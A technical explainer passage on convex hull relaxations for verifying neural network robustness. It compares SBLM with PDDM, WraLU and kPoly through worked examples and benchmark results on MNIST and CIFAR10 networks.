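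The general reason is that SBLM adds an output only to a polytope on which that output is linear. When it adds y1 to K2, every point of K2 has x1 ≤ 0, so y1 = 0 is correct for the corners and all their averages. A linear output can be added before or after taking a hull with the same result. With exact hulls, SBLM therefore returns the same joint hull that kPoly computes in one step, whatever the order of the variables.

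PRIMA's relaxations aren't necessarily tighter than those of Ma and colleagues, since its own hulls are approximate. On random input polytopes with two to four inputs, Ma and colleagues report a more precise result than PRIMA's.

### What adding one output at a time gains

A group of k ReLUs takes 2^k − 1 hull computations, and most of them are in the lower dimensions.

| k | Leaves | Hull computations |
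|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 in three dimensions, 1 in four |
| 3 | 8 | 4 in four dimensions, 2 in five, 1 in six |
| 4 | 16 | 8 in five dimensions, 4 in six, 2 in seven, 1 in eight |

Müller and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to a single hull in 2k dimensions. Polytopes in fewer dimensions usually have fewer inequalities and corners, so each hull takes less time to compute. The approximate algorithm is also more precise in fewer dimensions, since it is exact in up to three and loses precision slowly beyond that.

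For a pair of ReLUs, the exactness guarantee covers only the first two hulls, as in the example. PRIMA usually works with triples, whose first hulls are already four-dimensional, so the guarantee covers none of the steps. The only remaining benefit is that precision is lost more slowly in four and five dimensions than in six.

The time saved is also limited, because PRIMA still computes the last hull in all 2k dimensions, and for ReLUs that hull involves as many distinct corners as kPoly's single hull. Every corner of every leaf remains a corner of the final polytope. In the example, the leaves have seven distinct corners in total, and the final polytope has the same seven with their outputs attached.

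A runtime comparison on the MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs is consistent with this. Over 100 images, verification took an average of 133.3 seconds per image with the direct exact hull, 107.0 seconds when SBLM built the same exact hulls step by step, and 15.5 seconds when PDDM replaced the exact hulls inside SBLM. All three versions verified 28 images. The decomposition alone reduces the runtime by only about 20%, and most of the gain appears when it is combined with the approximate algorithm. It is unclear how much PDDM would gain without the decomposition, since no run applied it directly in six dimensions.

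For groups of four, where the exact hull takes several minutes, SBLM with PDDM needs less than 50 milliseconds.

### Sigmoid and tanh

SBLM uses only the facts that the ReLU's input range splits into two intervals and that its output has a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each interval. For the ReLU, these bounds coincide (y ≥ x and y ≤ x on one interval, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 on the other). The same steps work for a function whose bounds don't coincide, but the result is no longer exact.

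The sigmoid e^x/(1 + e^x) and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are smooth S-shaped functions, which curve upwards for negative x and downwards for positive x. Müller and colleagues cut the input range at a point c, which they choose so that the area between the bounds is as small as possible. On each interval, from l' to u', they use the bounds that DeepPoly uses for S-shaped functions f:

- The upper line passes through the right end of the curve, (u', f(u')). Its slope is that of the straight line between the two ends if u' ≤ 0, and otherwise the smaller of the derivatives f'(l') and f'(u').
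- The lower line passes through the left end, (l', f(l')). Its slope is that of the straight line between the two ends if l' ≥ 0, and otherwise the smaller of the two derivatives.

For tanh between −2 and 2, the two lines are parallel without a split and enclose an area of 6.58. With a split at c = 0, which is the best point in this symmetric case, each half leaves a thin triangle. The hull of the two triangles has an area of 3.29, exactly half the area without a split.

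This is still far from the best convex relaxation. At x = 0, where tanh is 0, the hull allows any y up to 0.82, just as the unsplit bounds do. The true convex hull of the curve allows y only up to 0.20. Most of the difference comes from the upper line on the right half, which touches the curve at x = 2 and is much too high near 0.

The method accepts more than one lower or upper bound per interval, so adding bounds can tighten the relaxation. For example, tanh(x) never exceeds x for positive x, so one can add y ≤ x on the right half. This lowers the largest y allowed at x = 0 from 0.82 to 0.32. However, each additional bound adds corners to the pieces, which makes the hull computations larger.

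The decomposition matters more for these functions than for the ReLU, because adding an output can double the number of corners, turning a corner of a leaf into one point on the lower bound and one on the upper bound. If a group has three neurons and each of the eight leaves is a box with eight corners, adding all three outputs at once turns each corner into as many as eight points, for a total of up to 512 in six dimensions. SBLM's first hulls each involve at most 32 points in four dimensions. Müller and colleagues report that the direct exact computation can take minutes for one such group, while SBLM with PDDM takes 10 milliseconds.

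### MaxPool and other functions

MaxPool returns the largest of d inputs. An interval for each input is not enough to make it linear, so SBLM splits the input polytope into d regions instead. In region i, x_i is at least as large as the other inputs, so the output is y = x_i. Each node of the tree then has d children instead of two.

With two inputs between 0 and 1, the split runs along the diagonal x1 = x2. The two halves are triangles, and attaching the output to their corners gives four distinct points, written as (x1, x2, y): (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their hull is a tetrahedron with the inequalities

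y ≥ x1, y ≥ x2, y ≤ 1 and y ≤ x1 + x2.

This relaxation proves that the maximum is at most 1. When a network computes the same maximum with one ReLU and one stable neuron, k-ReLU can only prove an upper bound of 1.5. Müller and colleagues describe the MaxPool version, but the networks they list in their experiments use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations.

To apply SBLM to any other activation function, one has to supply two things:

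- Regions that together contain every input the function can receive. They can be intervals or, for functions of several inputs, polyhedra.
- At least one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each region, valid wherever the region overlaps the neuron's input range.

Both may depend on l and u, and one group may mix different functions. The result is sound as long as the bounds are, because every real input lies in some region, its output lies between that region's bounds, and taking the hulls only adds points.

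The relaxation is exact, up to the error of the hull algorithm, for every function that is linear on each region. For a leaky ReLU, the only change is that y = αx, with a small slope α, replaces y = 0 for negative inputs. Functions with more pieces take more time, since m regions per neuron give m^k leaves. A triple of ReLUs has 8 leaves, and a triple of functions with three linear pieces each has 27.

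## How can a convex hull be approximated quickly and still be sound?

SBLM computes seven convex hulls for every group of three ReLUs, and a network can have thousands of groups. The Partial Double Description Method (PDDM) saves time by finding only some of the inequalities that describe each hull. Every inequality it returns holds on both polytopes it merges, so the region these inequalities describe always contains the exact hull. The region may be larger than the hull, but the relaxation is still sound.

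### Why a missing inequality does no harm

Like the classical double description method, PDDM works with the dual of a polytope. Each point (a1, a2) in the dual represents an inequality a1x1 + a2x2 ≤ 1 that holds on the polytope. An inequality holds on the hull of two polytopes exactly when it holds on both, so the dual of the hull is the intersection of the two duals.

Duality also reverses inclusion: a smaller dual belongs to a larger polytope. Take again the square with corners (±1, ±1), whose dual has the corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Three changes to that list have very different effects:

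- Dropping (1, 0) removes the inequality x1 ≤ 1. The polytope now extends to the right without limit, but it still contains the square.
- Replacing (1, 0) with (0.5, 0), which lies inside the dual, gives x1 ≤ 2. This is loose but true on the whole square.
- Replacing (1, 0) with (1.25, 0), which lies outside the dual, gives x1 ≤ 0.8. This cuts off two corners of the square, so it is unsound.

An algorithm may therefore skip corners of the dual, but it must never list a point outside the dual. Müller and colleagues build this rule into a data structure called the partial double description. It pairs the complete list of a polytope's inequalities with a list of points that satisfy all of them. The list of points may omit some of the polytope's corners.

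PDDM uses this structure in the dual space. Translating back swaps the lists of corners and inequalities, so the hull has a complete list of corners and an incomplete list of inequalities. For ReLUs, the list of corners stays complete at every level of SBLM's tree because attaching an output to a corner is exact. Only the inequalities lose precision, and each merge tests its new inequalities against the true corners.

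### Batch intersection and ray shooting

Where the classical method adds inequalities one at a time, PDDM adds all of them in a single step, batch intersection. A small example is the hull of the square above and the triangle with corners (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−0.5, −0.5). The exact hull is a pentagon with five inequalities:

- x1 ≥ −1
- x2 ≥ −1
- x1 − 2x2 ≤ 3
- −2x1 + x2 ≤ 3
- x1 + x2 ≤ 3

Start from the square. Its inequalities x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≥ −1, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 are the dual points (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The triangle's corners impose the conditions 3a1 ≤ 1, 3a2 ≤ 1 and −(a1 + a2)/2 ≤ 1. Batch intersection then does the following:

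1. It sorts the points. Inner points meet every condition strictly, boundary points meet every condition but at least one only with equality, and outer points violate at least one. Here (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are inner points, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are outer points.
2. It moves in a straight line from each inner point towards each outer point and stops at the first condition that would fail. This is ray shooting.
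3. It keeps the inner points, the boundary points and the stopping points, and drops the outer points.

On the way from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), for example, the points are (−1 + t, t) with t rising from 0 to 1. The condition 3a2 ≤ 1 stops the ray at t = 1/3, at the point (−2/3, 1/3), which stands for −2x1 + x2 ≤ 3. The four rays give:

| From | Towards | Inequality at the stopping point |
|---|---|---|
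| x1 ≥ −1 | x2 ≤ 1 | −2x1 + x2 ≤ 3 |
| x1 ≥ −1 | x1 ≤ 1 | x1 ≤ 3 |
| x2 ≥ −1 | x1 ≤ 1 | x1 − 2x2 ≤ 3 |
| x2 ≥ −1 | x2 ≤ 1 | x2 ≤ 3 |

Ray shooting amounts to combining a valid inequality with an invalid one, giving the invalid one as much weight as possible while every vertex of the other polytope still satisfies the result.

This pass misses x1 + x2 ≤ 3, the triangle's long side. In the dual, that inequality is the corner (1/3, 1/3), where two of the new conditions meet. A ray stops at the first condition it reaches, so it hits such a corner only by chance. Without this inequality, the region extends to (3, 3), and its area is 14 instead of 9.5.

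### The pass in the other direction

PDDM then repeats the procedure with the roles of the square and triangle swapped. The triangle's inequalities are x1 + x2 ≤ 3, −7x1 + x2 ≤ 3 and x1 − 7x2 ≤ 3, and only the first holds on the square. PDDM keeps it and shoots rays towards the other two. The rays stop at −2x1 + x2 ≤ 3 and x1 − 2x2 ≤ 3, which PDDM had already found when it started from the square.

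On its own this pass is no better, because it misses x1 ≥ −1 and x2 ≥ −1, and its three inequalities describe a triangle of area 13.5. Together, the two passes give all five inequalities of the pentagon, plus the redundant x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 3. Müller and colleagues report that combining both directions was crucial for keeping the loss of precision small.

### Pruning the list

Redundant inequalities accumulate over successive merges. The usual redundancy test, which checks whether removing an inequality changes the polytope, takes too much computation when the list of corners in the dual is incomplete. PDDM uses a simpler rule, A-irredundancy. It records the corners at which each inequality holds with equality, and deletes an inequality if another one holds with equality at all of the same corners and at least one more. If two inequalities hold with equality at exactly the same corners, PDDM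 keeps either one and deletes the other.

In the example, x1 ≤ 3 touches the pentagon only at (3, 0), and x1 + x2 ≤ 3 touches it at (3, 0) and (0, 3). PDDM therefore deletes x1 ≤ 3. It deletes x2 ≤ 3 for the same reason, which leaves exactly the pentagon's five sides.

Deleting an inequality is always sound, but it can reduce precision if the list is incomplete. The published PDDM pseudocode prunes after each pass and again at the end. In this example, pruning after the pass from the square removes x1 ≤ 3, because x1 − 2x2 ≤ 3 also touches (3, 0), and removes x2 ≤ 3 for the same reason. The remaining region is unbounded, but the pass from the triangle still supplies the missing inequality, so the final result is exact.

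### Soundness

Every point from a batch intersection lies in the true intersection of the two duals (Theorem 4.1 of the PRIMA paper). Inner and boundary points meet all conditions of the second dual by definition. A stopping point lies between two points of the first dual, so it belongs to that dual by convexity. It also meets all conditions of the second dual because the ray stops before any of them fails. Combining the passes and pruning never adds a point outside the intersection, so every inequality that PDDM returns holds on the exact hull.

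The argument assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding errors, a computed inequality could cut off a corner by a tiny amount.

### Is PDDM exact in low dimensions?

Theorem 4.4 states that PDDM gives the exact hull of polytopes in up to three dimensions, provided that their initial descriptions are complete. The proof considers a corner of the intersection in the dual, where three faces meet. There are three possibilities:

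- All three faces belong to the same polytope. The corner is then a corner of that polytope, and one of the passes keeps it.
- Two faces belong to one polytope and the third to the other. The corner then lies where an edge of the first polytope crosses a face of the second, and a ray between the edge's endpoints finds it.
- The same holds with the roles of the polytopes exchanged.

In four dimensions, two faces from each polytope can meet to form a corner. That corner lies on no edge of either polytope, so the argument fails.

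The proof has a gap in the second case. A ray must start from an inner point, but both endpoints of the edge can be outer points. Take the diamond with corners (±3, 0) and (0, ±3) and the square with corners (±2, ±2). Every inequality of either shape fails at a corner of the other. For example, the diamond's x1 + x2 ≤ 3 fails at (2, 2), and the square's x1 ≤ 2 fails at (3, 0). Neither pass has an inner point, so neither shoots a ray, and the published algorithm returns an empty list. The exact hull is an octagon whose eight inequalities include 2x1 + x2 ≤ 6. An empty list is sound, since it excludes nothing, but it is far from exact, so the theorem is false as stated, even in two dimensions.

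SBLM merges polytopes that lie on opposite sides of a plane such as x2 = 0 and meet there, rather than crossing like this. The polytopes it merges are flat and don't surround the origin, so their inequalities can't all take the form a·x ≤ 1. Müller and colleagues therefore write each inequality as "expression ≥ 0" and store its coefficients, including the constant, as one vector. The vectors of all inequalities that hold on a polytope form a cone, and ray shooting works the same way in that cone.

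The cut-off diamond shows what happens. The merge that produced K2 joined an upper leaf, where y2 = x2, and a lower leaf, where y2 = 0. The lower leaf has the corners (0, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0), written as (x1, x2, y2). On the upper leaf 1.2 − x2 ≥ 0 and x2 − y2 ≥ 0 both hold, but x2 − y2 ≥ 0 fails on the lower leaf at (0, −2, 0). A ray from the first inequality towards the second passes through

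1.2 − x2 + λ(x2 − y2) ≥ 0.

At (0, −2, 0) the left side is 3.2 − 2λ, so the ray stops at λ = 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives 0.75 + 0.375x2 − y2 ≥ 0, the upper inequality of the triangle relaxation. The ray from 2 + x1 − x2 ≥ 0 stops at λ = 2 and gives 2 + x1 + x2 − 2y2 ≥ 0, which covers both left edges of the diamond.

That second start is a boundary point, because 2 + x1 − x2 is zero at the lower leaf's corner (−2, 0, 0). The pseudocode, as published, shoots rays only from strictly inner points, so neither pass would find this inequality. Müller and colleagues list it in K2, so their implementation presumably shoots rays from boundary points as well.

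With such starts, the first merge for a pair of ReLUs is always exact. Apart from the sides that contain a whole leaf, every side of the hull contains an edge of one of the two leaves. Suppose it is the upper leaf, with the edge given by h ≥ 0. Because y2 = x2 on that leaf, the side's inequality has the form h + λ(x2 − y2) ≥ 0, up to scaling. On the lower leaf, y2 is 0 and x2 is at most 0, which leaves two cases:

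- If λ is positive or zero, h ≥ 0 also holds on the lower leaf. It can serve as the start of a ray towards x2 − y2 ≥ 0.
- If λ is negative, the ray can start from y2 − x2 ≥ 0, which holds on both leaves, and go towards h ≥ 0.

The same argument works for an edge of the lower leaf, with y2 in place of y2 − x2.

### The cost of one merge

Theorem 4.5 bounds the time for merging two polytopes that each have at most n_a inequalities and n_v corners by

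O(n_v · n_a⁴ + n_a² log(n_a²)).

The paper's overview describes this as quadratic in the number of inequalities, but the formula contains a fourth power. The number of points that ray shooting produces does grow quadratically. If half of the n_a points are inner and half are outer, there are n_a²/4 rays per pass. Testing each ray against the n_v corners takes time proportional to n_v · n_a².

The fourth power comes from pruning, which compares every point with every other. With n_a = 20, the two passes produce at most 240 points, which require about 29,000 comparisons. With n_a = 40, they produce at most 880 points, which require about 387,000. Each comparison checks up to n_v corners. The other term is the time to sort the points beforehand.

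The running time is linear in n_v, whereas Chazelle's optimal exact algorithm takes time of order n_v³ in the six dimensions of a triple. But n_a⁴ is also large, so the worst-case bounds alone don't explain why PDDM is faster for triples. The theorem also covers only one merge. Without pruning, each merge could roughly square the length of the list for the next one, so pruning both reduces the time for a single merge and keeps later merges small.

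### Speed and precision against exact hulls

On the roughly 360 triples that Müller and colleagues examined for one MNIST image, SBLM with PDDM computed the constraints about 200 times faster than the exact method. It returned 44 constraints per triple, compared with 156 for the exact method, but the average volume of its relaxation in the six-dimensional input-output space was only about 5% larger than the exact hull's. The triangle relaxations gave about four times the volume.

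PDDM leaves out 112 constraints on average, but this hardly changes the volume. The exact hull seems to have many small sides that cut off only slivers. Leaving out these constraints can still weaken verification, because the LP's optimum lies at a corner, and a sliver can contain that corner.

The number of verified images is a more direct test. Without refined bounds, the verifier verified equally many of the first 100 images with exact and approximate hulls. When it also used LPs to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, it verified 52 images with exact hulls, in an average of 313 seconds, and 55 with PDDM's approximate hulls, in 99.8 seconds. The less precise relaxation can do better because these LPs run under a time limit. With fewer constraints, fewer LPs time out, and the verifier gets tighter bounds. The difference of three images is small, but there is no sign that the lost precision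 reduces the number of verified images on this network.

### Building the ReLU hull directly

PDDM can merge any two polytopes. WraLU, by Ma and colleagues, instead uses the shape of the ReLU. It computes the corners of the group's input region once, then extends the region's inequalities to the outputs without splitting the region into 2^k leaves.

Let g ≥ 0 be one of the input inequalities, where g is a linear expression in x1, …, xk. For the first output, WraLU considers two candidates:

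g − β·y1 ≥ 0 and g − β'·(y1 − x1) ≥ 0.

WraLU makes β and β' as large as the corners allow, so β is the smallest value of g/y1 over the corners with x1 > 0, and β' is the smallest value of g/(y1 − x1) over the corners with x1 < 0. If g ≥ 0 is a side of the input region, at least one of β and β' is 0. WraLU keeps the candidate whose β or β' is positive, or g ≥ 0 itself if both are 0. The result then replaces g for the next output. Finally, WraLU adds the lower inequalities y_i ≥ 0 and y_i ≥ x_i.

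On the cut-off diamond, take g = 2 + x1 + x2. The corners with x1 > 0 are (2, 0) and (0.8, 1.2), where g/y1 is 4/2 = 2 and 4/0.8 = 5, so β = 2. At the corner (−2, 0), g is 0, so β' = 0. WraLU therefore keeps 2 + x1 + x2 − 2y1 ≥ 0. For the second output, this expression divided by y2 is 2 at both (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, 1.2), which gives

2 + x1 + x2 − 2y1 − 2y2 ≥ 0.

The diamond's other three edges lead to the same joint constraint, and x2 ≤ 1.2 leads to y2 ≤ 0.375x2 + 0.75. These inequalities and the four lower ones make up the exact hull.

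The octahedral constraints often include inequalities that do not touch any corner of the region. For these, β and β' are both positive, and neither candidate is always tighter. WraLU then subtracts both terms, which is sound because either y1 or y1 − x1 is 0 for a true ReLU output.

If WraLU's inequality holds at the corners of the input region, it holds for every input in the region. This is because, for true outputs, y1 = max(0, x1) and y1 − x1 = max(0, −x1), and both are convex functions of x1. Subtracting non-negative multiples of these functions from a linear expression leaves a concave function. A concave function that is at least 0 at every corner of a polytope is at least 0 on the whole polytope.

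For m input inequalities and k ReLUs, the output has at most m + 2k inequalities. This bound is 32 for a triple with 26 octahedral constraints, below PDDM's average of 44. It is 88 for groups of four and 252 for groups of five. For a group with d inputs, Ma and colleagues state a running time of O(d² · n_a · n_v), excluding the time to find the input region's corners.

### What each method misses

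The argument about concave functions also shows which inequalities WraLU cannot build. It never adds a positive multiple of an output to the left side, so it misses every side of the hull that needs one. Ma and colleagues give an example with the input region

x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≥ −1, x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

WraLU finds seven inequalities for this triangle and misses two sides of the exact hull:

- 2 − x1 + 2x2 + y1 − 3y2 ≥ 0
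- 2 + 2x1 − x2 − 3y1 + y2 ≥ 0

At x1 = x2 = 1 and y2 = 1, WraLU's relaxation allows y1 = 1.5, but the exact hull limits y1 to 4/3.

The same region shows where PDDM loses precision in four dimensions. Suppose SBLM adds y2 first and y1 last. The last merge joins a part with x1 ≥ 0 and y1 = x1 to a part with x1 ≤ 0 and y1 = 0. The first of the two missing inequalities is the sum of y1 − x1 ≥ 0, which holds on both parts, and 2 + 2x2 − 3y2 ≥ 0, which holds only on the part with x1 ≥ 0. A ray from one of these inequalities towards the other finds the missing one, again provided rays may start from boundary points.

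The second one is out of reach. In terms of the part with x1 ≥ 0, it is

(2 − x1 − x2) + y2 + 3(x1 − y1) ≥ 0,

which combines three inequalities, and a ray combines only two. It also takes three inequalities of the other part. PDDM therefore excludes y1 = 1 with y2 = 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, but not y1 = 1.5 with y2 = 1. If SBLM adds the outputs in the opposite order, PDDM finds the second inequality and misses the first.

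WraLU's result can depend on the order of the outputs too. Ma and colleagues therefore test WraLUX, which runs WraLU once in the default order and once in reverse and keeps both sets of inequalities. On this triangle, both orders give the same result, so WraLUX doesn't improve on WraLU.

### WraLU against PRIMA on random regions

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on random input regions with two, three and four inputs. They estimated volumes by drawing random points and counting how many fell inside each relaxation. The table gives averages, with volumes as multiples of the exact hull's volume.

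| Inputs | Method | Volume | Time | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | exact hull | 1 | 1.4 ms | 12.5 |
| 2 | SBLM with PDDM | 2.4 | 0.16 ms | 12.3 |
| 2 | WraLU | 1.3 | 0.21 ms | 16 |
| 3 | exact hull | 1 | 381 ms | 394 |
| 3 | SBLM with PDDM | 4.1 | 1.1 ms | 53 |
| 3 | WraLU | 2.1 | 0.36 ms | 39 |
| 4 | exact hull | 1 | 596 s | 38,035 |
| 4 | SBLM with PDDM | about 6 | 21 ms | 282 |
| 4 | WraLU | about 4 | 0.76 ms | 80 |

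(The volumes for four inputs are rough because the paper prints the exact hull's volume with only one significant digit.)

WraLU is slightly slower than PRIMA's method for pairs of ReLUs but about 27 times faster for groups of four. For three inputs, WraLUX uses 72 inequalities and reduces the approximation's volume to 1.5 times that of the exact hull.

However, the volume comparison gives WraLU an advantage. PRIMA's implementation accepts only octahedral regions, so Ma and colleagues ran it on a larger octahedral region enclosing each random region, while WraLU worked on the original. This probably explains much of the gap, since PDDM should lose little precision with two inputs, yet its volume is 2.4 times the exact one. It would also explain why Müller and colleagues measured a loss of only 5% for triples, because they compared both hulls on the same octahedral regions. In actual verification,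 PRIMA and WraLU both start from octahedral regions.

Whether WraLU returns a short list of inequalities also depends on the input constraints. The paper tests two settings, and the table shows the one with fewer input constraints. The paper describes this setting as 3^n random constraints for n inputs, but the counts fit n³. With three inputs and 81 random constraints instead of 27, WraLU returned 93 inequalities and PRIMA's method returned 52.

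### WraLU inside PRIMA

To compare the methods in a verifier, Ma and colleagues replaced SBLM and PDDM with WraLU inside PRIMA, keeping PRIMA's grouping and DeepPoly's octahedral constraints. On an MNIST network with 110 neurons, they varied the groups and counted how many of 100 correctly classified images each version verified. The triangle relaxation alone verified 44. The runs below use a partition size of 100.

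| Group size | Overlap | PRIMA: verified | PRIMA: total time (s) | With WraLU: verified | With WraLU: total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 56 | 184 | 58 | 103 |
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 258 | 62 | 145 |
| 4 | 2 | 65 | 3,640 | 66 | 1,791 |
| 5 | 1 | – | – | 58 | 628 |
| 5 | 2 | – | – | 71 | 7,067 |

PRIMA's implementation uses groups of at most four neurons. Groups of five helped only when they overlapped in two neurons, and the best result took about 70 seconds per image. Groups of four that overlap in one neuron took 1.5 seconds. Allowing an overlap of three neurons raised the number of groups of five to almost 495,000, and the number of verified images fell to 49, close to the number verified with the triangle relaxation alone. Ma and colleagues report that LP solvers often have numerical problems with hundreds of thousands of constraints.

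They then tested ten existing MNIST and CIFAR10 networks with 100 images each. Numerical problems affected the results on one network. Across the other nine, WraLU and PRIMA each verified 517 images with groups of three, and WraLU reduced the total runtime by 12%. With groups of four, WraLU verified 535 images and PRIMA 528, and WraLU reduced the runtime by 16%. On twelve larger networks with groups of three, WraLU verified 665 of 1,200 images and PRIMA 640, although PRIMA did better on one network.

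Total runtime improves much less than the 27-fold speedup for a single hull because the verifier still has to compute the octahedral constraints and solve the LPs. The number of verified images differs by only a few per hundred in most cases, which fits the triangular example, where each method misses inequalities and neither is clearly tighter. Shorter lists of inequalities may also have helped WraLU by making the LPs easier to solve.

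### Other activation functions

WraLU's argument needs outputs that are convex functions of the inputs and linear on each piece. Leaky ReLU and MaxPool meet this condition, so the construction carries over to them almost unchanged. *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extends the approach to functions that don't meet it, such as sigmoid and tanh, with a method called WraAct. According to the paper's abstract, WraAct simplifies the local shape of a function using functions with two linear pieces, then approximates the hulls of these simpler functions.

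Bounding an activation f with continuous functions that have two linear pieces can be sound. Each such function is either convex or concave. Suppose f lies below a convex one, h. If g − β·h(x) ≥ 0 holds with β ≥ 0, then g − β·f(x) ≥ 0 also holds, because f(x) ≤ h(x). Concave functions below f work the same way when β ≤ 0. The precision depends on how closely the two-piece functions follow f.

Ma, Wang and Bai's project page reports verifying up to 20 more images out of 100 than PRIMA, and computing hulls for groups of up to eight neurons within 10 seconds. Ma later built wraact, a Python library that covers seven types of activation, and reports times of 0.20 to 1.66 milliseconds per hull for practical group sizes. For networks that contain only ReLUs, the older project page *WraAct* describes either tool as suitable but WraLU as optimised for this case.

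## How many more properties do k-ReLU and PRIMA verify, and at what runtime?

A tighter relaxation is worth its extra computation only if it turns inconclusive results into proofs. Singh and colleagues tested kPoly on nine ReLU networks, and Müller and colleagues later tested PRIMA on the same networks. Both verifiers combine the joint constraints with other techniques, so the numbers below are measurements of each complete verifier, not of the joint constraints alone.

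### The two pipelines

kPoly first runs DeepPoly, which takes less than a second on the fully connected networks. If DeepPoly proves the property, kPoly stops. Otherwise it adds the joint constraints of every group to the network's LP and solves it once for each of the nine competing classes.

On fully connected networks, kPoly also uses LPs before this final check to tighten the bounds on ReLU inputs. Layer by layer, it solves two LPs for each input that can be positive, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. The tighter bounds shrink that ReLU's relaxation, which in turn shrinks the relaxations in later layers.

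On convolutional and residual networks, kPoly skips this refinement, so it uses the joint constraints only in the final LPs. The largest network tested has 107,496 neurons, and refining all of them could require solving about 215,000 LPs per image.

PRIMA runs similar steps from fastest to slowest. It tries DeepPoly, or GPUPoly on convolutional networks, and then solves LPs with the joint constraints of many overlapping groups. It uses slower refinements only if the image is still undecided. PRIMA also looks for counterexamples. When an LP has a negative minimum, PRIMA takes the input pixel values from the solution and runs the real network on that image. The property is false if the network misclassifies the image, and otherwise the result stays inconclusive.

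### Encoding some ReLUs exactly

Both pipelines treat a few ReLUs without any relaxation. They use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input bounds l and u, the encoding adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. If a = 0, the second line gives y ≤ 0, so y = 0. These are the two cases of the ReLU. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities would describe exactly the triangle relaxation. A MILP solver starts from this relaxation and then tries setting the variables to 0 or 1, which can take exponential time.

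Singh et al. and Müller et al. therefore use the MILP encoding only where it involves few ReLUs. On fully connected networks, both use it to tighten the input bounds of the second ReLU layer, which depend only on the ReLUs of the first. The first layer needs no refinement because DeepPoly exactly bounds its inputs, which are affine functions of the pixels. For the third and later layers, both verifiers use LPs, and Müller et al. report that encoding more layers as MILPs does not scale on these networks.

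On convolutional networks, PRIMA instead encodes some of the ReLUs in the last one or two layers exactly. These layers are usually narrow, and the exact encoding goes directly into the final check.

### Which step takes the time

Computing exact hulls takes up much of kPoly's runtime. When Müller and colleagues used exact hulls in their own pipeline on the network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, computing the joint constraints dominated the runtime. With their approximate hulls, this step took about half of the runtime on that network and only 7% on a convolutional CIFAR10 network, where solving the LPs became the bottleneck.

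Refining the bounds of individual neurons further increases the time spent on LPs. In the network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, the ReLUs in layers two to five have 400 inputs in total, so refinement can take up to 800 LP solves, compared with nine for the final check. The next table gives the average time per image on this network over 100 MNIST images, with PRIMA's joint constraints used in every row.

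| Steps in the pipeline | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|
| Joint constraints and final LPs | 16.6 |
| … and neuron bounds refined with LPs | 99.4 |
| … and MILPs for the second layer's bounds | 115.2 |
| … and the last two layers encoded exactly | 189.2 |

Refining the bounds took 24.2 seconds per image when the LPs contained only the triangle relaxations, and 99.4 seconds when they also contained joint constraints.

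### kPoly against DeepPoly and RefineZono

Singh and colleagues took the first 1,000 test images for each network and kept those the network classified correctly. They then tried to prove robustness for each remaining image, choosing ε separately for each network to make the problem hard.

Six of the networks classify MNIST digits and three classify CIFAR10 images. Singh and colleagues call the fully connected networks 6×100, 9×100, 6×200 and 9×200. Müller and colleagues rename them 5×100, 8×100, 5×200 and 8×200 because they have only five or eight hidden layers. The tables below use the corrected names.

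The baselines are DeepPoly alone and RefineZono, an earlier verifier from the same research group. RefineZono starts from DeepZ, a fast method that encloses a layer's values in a zonotope (a centrally symmetric polytope), and refines the result with LP and MILP solvers. Each cell gives the number of verified regions, with the average runtime per image in brackets.

| Network | Correct images | ε | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
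|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 960 | 0.026 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) |
| MNIST 8×100 | 947 | 0.026 | 182 (0.4 s) | 304 (411 s) | 369 (171 s) |
| MNIST 5×200 | 972 | 0.015 | 292 (0.5 s) | 341 (570 s) | 574 (187 s) |
| MNIST 8×200 | 950 | 0.015 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 980 | 0.12 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 929 | 0.3 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) |
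| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | 630 | 2/255 | 359 (4 s) | 347 (716 s) | 399 (86 s) |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 631 | 2/255 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | 290 | 8/255 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) |

kPoly verified the most regions on every network. On the first five, it verified between 187 and 282 more than DeepPoly, which about doubled the count on most of them. On the last four, which had special training for robustness, the gain was between 2 and 40.

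On the 5×100 network, DeepPoly takes about five minutes for all 960 images, while kPoly takes about 82 hours. kPoly verifies 281 more regions than DeepPoly, which is about 17 minutes for each additional region. On the ResNet, kPoly takes more than seven hours to verify two more regions.

Runtime also varies widely around these averages, because kPoly solves LPs only for images on which DeepPoly fails. On the ResNet, DeepPoly fails on 47 images. If DeepPoly takes the same 12 seconds per image when run as part of kPoly, each of those 47 takes about eight minutes, and each of the other 243 takes 12 seconds.

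Singh and colleagues write that kPoly is faster than RefineZono on all networks, but in their table it is faster on only eight of the nine. On the ResNet, kPoly took more than three times as long as RefineZono.

### PRIMA against kPoly and OptC2V

Müller and colleagues added a third kind of baseline, OptC2V, from a 2020 paper by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and others. OptC2V is also more precise than the triangle relaxation, but it relaxes one ReLU at a time. It gains this precision by using the individual inputs to the affine layer before the ReLU.

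A small case shows what this gains. Let a ReLU have the input x = v1 + v2 − 1, where v1 and v2 each lie between 0 and 1. Then x lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle gives

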